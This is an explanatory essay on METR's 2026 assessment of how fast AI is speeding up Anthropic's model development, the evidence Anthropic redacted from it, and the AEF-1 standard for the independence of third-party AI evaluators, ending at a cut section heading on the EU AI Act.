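To learn whether AI helped a developer build a model faster, an evaluator has to see the developer's records and talk to its staff, because testing the finished model can't show this. METR did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it once had. Before METR published its report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

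The question matters because a developer whose models help build better models may speed up further with each new one, leaving less time to find and fix dangers. METR conducted a third-party evaluation when it measured the speed-up, and a third-party audit when it checked what Anthropic had written about the speed-up in a report on its models' risks. METR has been wary of the word "audit". According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything". But its reviews of Anthropic's reports fit the description, because they examine whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claims.

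### Who controlled the assessment

METR was already interested in the question. In July one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, argued in a piece listed in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone had plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on Anthropic's figure that each contributor now merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. But Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

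Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure, however, was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic also supplied the data, so METR was analysing evidence that the company had largely produced.

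The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR calls its access "unprecedented" and says it included forecasts for a future model.

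Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. One of the most useful details was the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. As Brinsa points out, outsiders who watch only public launches can't tell that a stronger model is already helping to build the next one.

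Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. This gave METR more independence than it had when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR wrote the first summary of that evaluation, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). The main evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, came from Anthropic, although METR ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

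### How much faster?

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Brinsa reports that the team wasn't unanimous and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on which models the evaluator includes. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

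Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, raises almost the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its own internal benchmarks, inflating its index scores. To decide between these explanations, an evaluator would need the same private tests from several developers, and competitors are unlikely to share them.

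### What the confidence interval leaves out

The true figure is less certain to lie within the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 than readers may think. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the spread of difficulty among the tasks. Other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

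Changing that assumption can change the answer even if every model's test results stay the same. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If a different assumption shrinks the distances at the top of the scale by 40%, the later rise becomes 11.4 points a year and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Suppose Anthropic usually gained 12 points a year but slowed to 6 points a year for six of the 19 months before October 2025. Its average over those 19 months would be about 10 points a year. A later pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times that average but only 1.6 times the usual pace. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic did have a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may have made the later increase look larger than it was.

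The interval leaves out these choices because it is calculated as if one set of them were correct. Write *r* for the true ratio and *A* for a set of assumptions. An evaluator who wants to include the uncertainty about *A* has to average over the alternatives:

*p*(*r* | data) = Σ *p*(*r* | *A*, data) × *p*(*A* | data)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the evaluator has settled on *A*. The second is the weight that each set of assumptions deserves. If most sets fit the data equally well, the data barely constrain the weights, so the evaluator has to use judgement.

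As a rough calculation, suppose the plausible estimates are spread evenly between 1.1 and 2.9 on a logarithmic scale, and each has the same random error as METR's main estimate. The combined 95% range would then run from about 1.0 (no acceleration) to about 3.2. METR's overall judgement put the lower end at about 1.3, and METR could draw on other evidence to support that judgement. Readers can't check most of that evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

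METR deserves credit for reporting the estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, since many evaluators would have published only the 1.9. The wider range should appear wherever the narrower one does. It would also have helped if METR had registered its baseline, models and main assumption about difficulty before seeing the data.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

A developer can improve its models faster for ordinary reasons, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR called this estimate subjective and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

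If progress has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then make progress about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. People quoting the assessment can easily confuse "twice as fast as before" with "twice as fast as without AI."

Staff gave mixed evidence about the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because an employee who writes an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run it.

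Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks a figure like 12 may be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers much more than overall progress. Progress depends on computing power and better methods, and finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.

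In a simplified version of Cotra's argument, training compute and better methods contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the rate of progress, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. If finding those methods depends equally on labour and experiments, and only labour increases, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of roughly 4 to 9, then raises her estimate to about 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

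Small changes in METR's figure have large effects on this calculation.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in finding better methods | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The rows cover the figures that METR said would not surprise it. A forecast of how soon AI will take over AI research should use this whole range, not only METR's central estimate, because the labour figure varies almost tenfold. The similarity between Cotra's 10 and the employees' 12 is weak support for either figure, since the poll was informal and Cotra describes her estimate as very uncertain.

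### The audit of May 2026

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. In its February report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and accepted the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

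Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that their wording might affect the answers. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the work.

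METR said that if it had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This distinction is useful in an audit because a developer that reaches the right conclusion through poor reasoning may repeat that reasoning about a more dangerous model.

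The audit also seems to have had a practical effect. METR wrote one review of the report it received and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It told readers to rely on the original review, which preserved a record of the faults. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

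### The factor-of-2 threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI abilities, includes a warning threshold for faster research. Cotra describes two conditions for reaching it in the version that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The second is that AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

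METR measured a slightly different ratio. It compared recent progress with an average that may include a slow stretch, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which is harder to double. But under the policy, expecting the doubling is enough to meet the threshold, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. An evaluator could reasonably judge that the threshold had been crossed with a measured ratio slightly below 2.

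In August Anthropic published another risk report, in which it wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version METR received was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

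METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". METR was right, because the uncertainty is measured in tenths, which is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was literally accurate, but it left out Anthropic's view that it might already have passed the threshold.

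METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if it is crossed before the danger arrives.

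A warning can be right even when the threshold probably hasn't been crossed. Suppose Anthropic put the chance that the true figure was at least 2 at 30%. It should give the warning if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *p* is that chance, *C* is the harm from a false alarm, and *L* is the harm from missing a real acceleration. At 30%, this means it should warn if a miss would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting until the figure is clearly above 2 makes sense only if false alarms do a lot of harm compared with misses.

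Anthropic wrote the threshold, supplies most of the measurements and decides when to declare it crossed. In the filing for its public share offering, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. An outside evaluator can publish a disagreement like this but can't make Anthropic change its decision.

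Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust hadn't done so for the August report and recommends that it at least do so next time. A review requested by the trust would be harder for the company's managers to refuse or narrow.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

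METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

According to Cotra, the missing material includes a wide range of further evidence for the acceleration and METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of it. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. That finding could affect how urgently governments act, but the public can't examine the reasoning behind it.

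According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

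This argument has some merit. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for achieving it would be unlikely to improve safety. Anthropic also has reason to be careful about what information it gives outsiders. METR's *Updates* disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, although METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

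But the same reason would apply to almost anything a company wants to keep from its competitors. Anthropic also had a stake in how the results looked, since evidence of fast progress may attract investors, while evidence that AI is the cause may bring the company closer to its own warning threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its redactions with either interest in mind, and METR could still publish its own conclusions. But METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, so the public has no independent judgement that each redaction was necessary.

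Outside assessments can avoid heavy redaction. In spring 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject. A company can describe how it supervises its agents without revealing much about how to train a better model, but data on the speed of its research may reveal that.

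Readers of the Anthropic assessment therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another competent team might have reached a different figure from the same documents.

### Is access enough?

The case for placing evaluators inside a developer is that they can answer questions outsiders can only guess at. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may have improved so much because Anthropic trained it with unusually large amounts of computing power, but its author couldn't find reliable estimates. METR had Anthropic's data on training compute and could reject faster compute growth as the explanation for the acceleration. An outsider also couldn't have discovered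 that the private risk report was less confident than the public one.

Embedded evaluators also let a company accept scrutiny without revealing its secrets to competitors, and a company that had to publish everything might refuse to let them in. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if the assessment couldn't happen without them. That is reasonable for a single assessment, but regulators shouldn't accept such redactions as the norm.

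Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of judging whether people could lose control of AI is too immature for evaluators to just certify that a company is safe. Companies' claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that readers have to trust the investigators' honesty but not their judgement.

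Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, since private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists can join the debate, and they gain much less from faster progress than company employees do. Publication also allows what she calls "evaluation of the evaluators". If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a developer could choose a friendly evaluator.

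The last reason applies most strongly to the Anthropic assessment. METR's conclusion may well be right, and its reviews show it is willing to criticise Anthropic. But a weaker evaluator could have written an equally confident summary, and readers could hardly have told the two apart. The reason about companies learning from each other applies less well, because Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers, not safety methods worth copying.

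Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR explained its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment are much further from being able to do so.

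Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that the results of outside evaluations are useful now that leading AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. A promise of access establishes what an evaluator may see, but not whether the material answers the question, whether the company has left something out, or whether anyone else can check the conclusion. In METR's case, the answers to those three questions differ from claim to claim.

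| Claim | What METR could check | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | Scores and internal release dates of unreleased models | The published estimates and how they vary with the assumptions |
| AI causes about 80% of the increase | Internal data and interviews | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | Internal analyses | Very little, for the same reason |
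| Research was "not yet" twice as fast in August | The private risk report | METR's account of it, including the figure of 1.97 |
| Anthropic's records are complete and accurate | Only partly, since Anthropic could refuse requests | Nothing directly |

Evaluators could reduce how much readers have to take on trust without revealing secrets. They could publish one estimate based only on the public evidence and another based on everything they saw, which would show how much the hidden evidence changed their estimate. They could also publish each team member's estimate, which would be especially helpful when the team disagrees, and list the requests the company refused, at least in general terms.

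A stronger check would be for a second evaluator to study the same unredacted evidence and record its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two teams reached 1.9 and 1.2, readers would learn more about the uncertainty from that gap than from any confidence interval. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed delay. After a year, much of it would probably be of little use to competitors but could still show whether METR had judged well.

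Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that legislators read the full assessment. Congress could demand documents that METR can only request. Legislators would still need experts to interpret the documents, preferably including some who had not worked on the original assessment.

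## AEF-1: rules for the independence of evaluators

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic couldn't see most of the evidence, so they had to trust METR's judgement. They would trust it less if METR depended on Anthropic for money, or if its staff hoped to work there. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions that evaluators can use to show how independent they were. Version 1, dated 4 December 2025, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR.

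### The standard and its checklist

AEF-1's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. Its authors include Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Stosz works at Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models; Foster works at METR; and Nedungadi works at SecureBio, which studies biological dangers.

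The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish for a particular evaluation. Some items are conditions, such as the rule in section 2.2 that the developer of the system must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Others require only disclosure. Under section 2.4, an evaluator with a potential conflict of interest can meet the requirement by disclosing it clearly, and numbered questions cover particular kinds of conflict, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator.

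AEF-1 is voluntary, and nobody appears to enforce it. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. The letter cites early adoption of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and calls for conditions of this kind to be codified and enforced. Those three organisations employ the three authors named above. It is normal to write standards one intends to use, but so far the evaluators who wrote AEF-1 also report on their own compliance, and no outside body is responsible for checking their reports.

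### METR's disclosures in November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what AEF-1's three subjects look like in practice.

| Subject | What METR disclosed | What a reader might still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: money | METR takes no payment for such work, but developers give it access and free use of their models | How much METR's other work depends on that access |
| Independence: staff | No member of the team also worked for Anthropic or a direct competitor | Whether anyone had worked there recently or hoped to |
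| Access | METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models | Whether different records would have changed the estimate |
| Transparency | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether a finding depended on it | Whether each redaction was necessary |

The statement about payment comes from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which covers all its risk assessments. Lorica summarises the limits on access. METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. But the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman pointed out in December that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

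Bak-Coleman's linked source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed the talks even though the question didn't ask about them. METR deserves credit for this, but AEF-1 has a weakness, because a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same truthful "No" without disclosing the talks.

METR's own conflict-of-interest policy has a broader test. Staff must write down the full details of any conflict and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether publishing this would give "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" materially less trust in the assessment. This covers talks about a job, family ties and anything else that a list of questions might omit. However, staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and they have an interest in guessing that the outsider wouldn't mind.

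### Gaps in the questions

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman applied METR's test to the whole forum and doubted that its members would pass. He traced the links between AI companies, the forum's members and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has funded much AI safety research. The head of one member, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI and worked for one of these charities. People involved with the forum responded by referring him to AEF-1. He then wrote a second post about its loopholes, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

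He thinks AEF-1 ignores what other fields have learned. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors manages with a conflict-of-interest policy of about a page. AEF-1 has 39 references, but nearly all are about AI, and roughly a third are to its authors' own work.

Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection is that the question about simultaneous work misses people who have just left the developer or finished a consulting contract. *PNAS*, a general science journal, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. He gives two examples. One researcher advised OpenAI on AI's ability to persuade people and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI lists that researcher as a contributor to its own 2024 safety report on the model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's study of four companies, including OpenAI, but the study's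 AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

The *PNAS* rule would require both people to disclose these ties. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, though, the rule covers past ties and wouldn't necessarily catch negotiations about a future job. AEF-1 needs one question about ties from the past few years and another about job offers and negotiations. Neither would exclude anyone or take more than a few minutes to answer, so the forum has little excuse for leaving them out.

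Another gap is that Section 2.2 forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't mention the developer's competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control the evaluator that assesses the other without breaking that clause. A competitor might want a harsh report, or it might want a lenient one in the hope of getting the same treatment.

Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology for panels that write medical guidelines. A panellist's tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. A panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

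His example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator working within the company it evaluates. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. But a stake doesn't necessarily give Anthropic control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether it has any.

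The forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point. It says that frontier AI companies, not just the one under assessment, should not own or govern embedded evaluation organisations. The forum could copy that sentence into section 2.2, but it would also have to specify how large a stake counts as ownership, since the letter doesn't.

AEF-1 covers some family ties, including shares held directly by a spouse. Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical case to show what it misses. Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

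According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. But section 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and any honest reading of it would cover Andy's sister. The medical editors' policy also uses general language, naming personal relationships and rivalries as possible sources of conflict. Specific questions still help, because people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it. A question about siblings, close friends and recent colleagues would be useful, though in a field this small almost everyone would have to say yes about colleagues.

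METR refuses payment, so someone else must fund its work, as with other nonprofit evaluators. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 bans control by the developer, but this doesn't cover a wealthy shareholder who finances the evaluator through a charity, because a donor isn't the developer.

He compares this with oil, tobacco and drug companies that fund research on their own products. The concern is well supported in medicine, where a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer more often reach favourable conclusions. But a manufacturer that pays for a study of its own drug has a much more direct interest in the result than a donor who owns shares in one of several AI companies. Many donors in this field also worry about dangerous AI and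 may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Either influence is a reason to name the largest donors and their holdings alongside the evaluation.

Bak-Coleman expects supporters to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his complaint is about the structure, not anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent. That is a fair standard for an organisation that asks for public trust. But an evaluator's connections, however suspicious they look, don't show that its findings are wrong, so a critic also has to examine its evidence.

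### The hope of being invited back

An evaluator may also soften its findings to keep its access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Of the 15 evaluations METR lists of particular models or groups of models, 12 were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

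Disclosure is a poor remedy here because every evaluator that needs a developer's permission has the same conflict. If they all disclosed it, readers still couldn't tell which ones had let it affect their findings. Medical journals have a similar problem with researchers who rely on drug companies for trials, and a form listing past payments doesn't solve it.

A contract can protect an evaluator's independence more than a disclosure can. In its letter, the forum asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers and evaluators agree in advance on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection. It also recommends rotating evaluators, since people who return to the same company may grow too friendly with it.

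With rotation, each new team must spend weeks learning how the company keeps its records. Rotation also doesn't stop evaluators from hoping to return later, especially if the developer picks the next team. A fixed term of several years, which the developer can't shorten because of a bad report, would do more to reduce the pressure on them. Someone other than the developer should choose the next team when the term ends.

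### Can a small field exclude everyone with ties?

The forum could reply that strict exclusion would leave too few people to do the work. Studying a developer's training records takes skills that people mostly learn at AI companies or at the few organisations that work with them. A ban on anyone employed by a developer in the past four years would remove some of the people best able to notice a misleading chart. Their replacements might be more independent but less competent, and so easier for the developer to fool.

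This is a good argument against a ban, but not against disclosure. The *PNAS* rule doesn't stop people from publishing, and the heart associations let conflicted experts contribute to the discussion. METR could similarly let a person who is negotiating with Anthropic explain the data but not take part in the final judgement. It could also publish an estimate made by team members without ties.

Decisions by companies and funders also help keep the field small. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes the field as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places, with people from the Global South consistently under-represented. If developers keep choosing the same few organisations, those will remain the only ones with experience. In its letter, the forum asks each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements, which would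 help newcomers gain experience beside an established team.

Evaluators with a conflict of interest can still be right. Cohere's researchers criticised LMArena's leaderboard while competing on it, yet LMArena changed some of its rules after they published their evidence. Outsiders could weigh the argument because the researchers explained their methods and interests. Readers can't weigh a heavily redacted report in the same way, so evaluators who work with secret evidence should meet a stricter standard of independence.

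### An independent evaluator can still choose a poor test

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators. These are separate problems, because a biased evaluator may misreport or soften the result of a good test, and removing that bias would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

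AEF-1 deals mainly with bias, so following it would not have prevented an evaluator from using the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator with no ties to any AI company could have met every item on the checklist and still relied on that benchmark.

The two failures can also occur together. An evaluator that wants to be invited back can choose a test that the model is likely to pass and then run it impeccably. Rules on money and employment reduce the temptation to do this, but a critic can detect it only if they know which other tests the evaluator considered and why it rejected them.

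The forum demands transparency about methods, but an evaluator can list its benchmark, prompts and scoring rule without explaining why success on that benchmark would show that a model is dangerous. AEF-1 sets operating conditions for an evaluation but doesn't provide a standard for deciding whether the evaluator chose the right criterion. PREP-Eval is more useful for that purpose because it requires evaluators to defend their choice of method.

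Canadian government guidance fills part of the same gap. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation, which risks or opportunities it tests for, and where its results apply. Readers can then judge whether the design, metrics and data suit the aim. The forum could add one checklist item for this explanation and the main alternative the evaluator rejected.

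The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the forum, has raised the same concern. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Independent organisations could all make the first two mistakes if they had similar training and worried about the same dangers. The letter's call for different viewpoints therefore matters as much for choosing good criteria as for avoiding bias.

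### Who selects, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Other proposals for outside assessment focus less on disclosure and more on the depth of the assessment or the developer's needs. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues at 27 other institutions proposed what they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* lists independence, clarity, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring among the proposal's eight principles.

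The proposal also defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use these levels to judge how much to trust a favourable verdict, which they can't do from AEF-1's answers about money and jobs. An auditor with no conflicts of interest who spent two weeks reading documents chosen by the company should inspire less confidence than one who could inspect its systems at any time.

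The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes outside assessment as something companies may use "where appropriate". Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) gives outside assessment three functions: confirming a developer's own safety tests, bringing in independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity to run tests. The third helps a company that lacks, say, virologists, but it makes the assessor more like a contractor than a critic. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for researchers who are more independent of the developer. Under that definition, many tests described as third-party would count as second-party.

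OpenAI's embedded assessments began in November 2026 with a first group of assessors. The table compares these assessments with the other arrangements and with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors stationed at power plants. Bak-Coleman regards the NRC inspectors as the model for embedded evaluation.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
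| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's funders, with free use of Anthropic's models | Either side, Anthropic by withdrawing access |
| Assessments described by the Frontier Model Forum | The developer | The developer, if it hires a contractor | The developer, within any contract |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Depends on its agreement with each assessor | OpenAI, by withdrawing access, unless the agreement prevents it |
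| Frontier AI audits, while they remain voluntary | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer, within any contract |
| Nuclear inspectors | The NRC | Mostly the plants, through fees to the NRC | The NRC |

The nuclear inspectors show that industry money needn't compromise an evaluator if the company can't choose who receives it. Two proposals would bring AI evaluation closer to this arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a common fund that the leading developers pay into, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still have to please the industry if the Forum also chose them.

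The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies select. That is nearly true of anything that requires access to a company's records, but it is too strong as a general claim, since METR and the US government's CAISI have tested Chinese models without asking their developers. A clearinghouse that chose the evaluator and guaranteed its funding would do more for independence than additional disclosure questions, provided that developers had to give the evaluator access.

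Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he regarded talking to METR as part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

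The public can't tell from these statements which account is right. In its letter, the forum asks companies to allow candid, one-to-one conversations between evaluators and relevant staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. The staff need the same protection and a written rule about what they may tell an evaluator, so that they and the company don't have to settle that question after a conversation.

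## The EU AI Act: what the law requires and of whom

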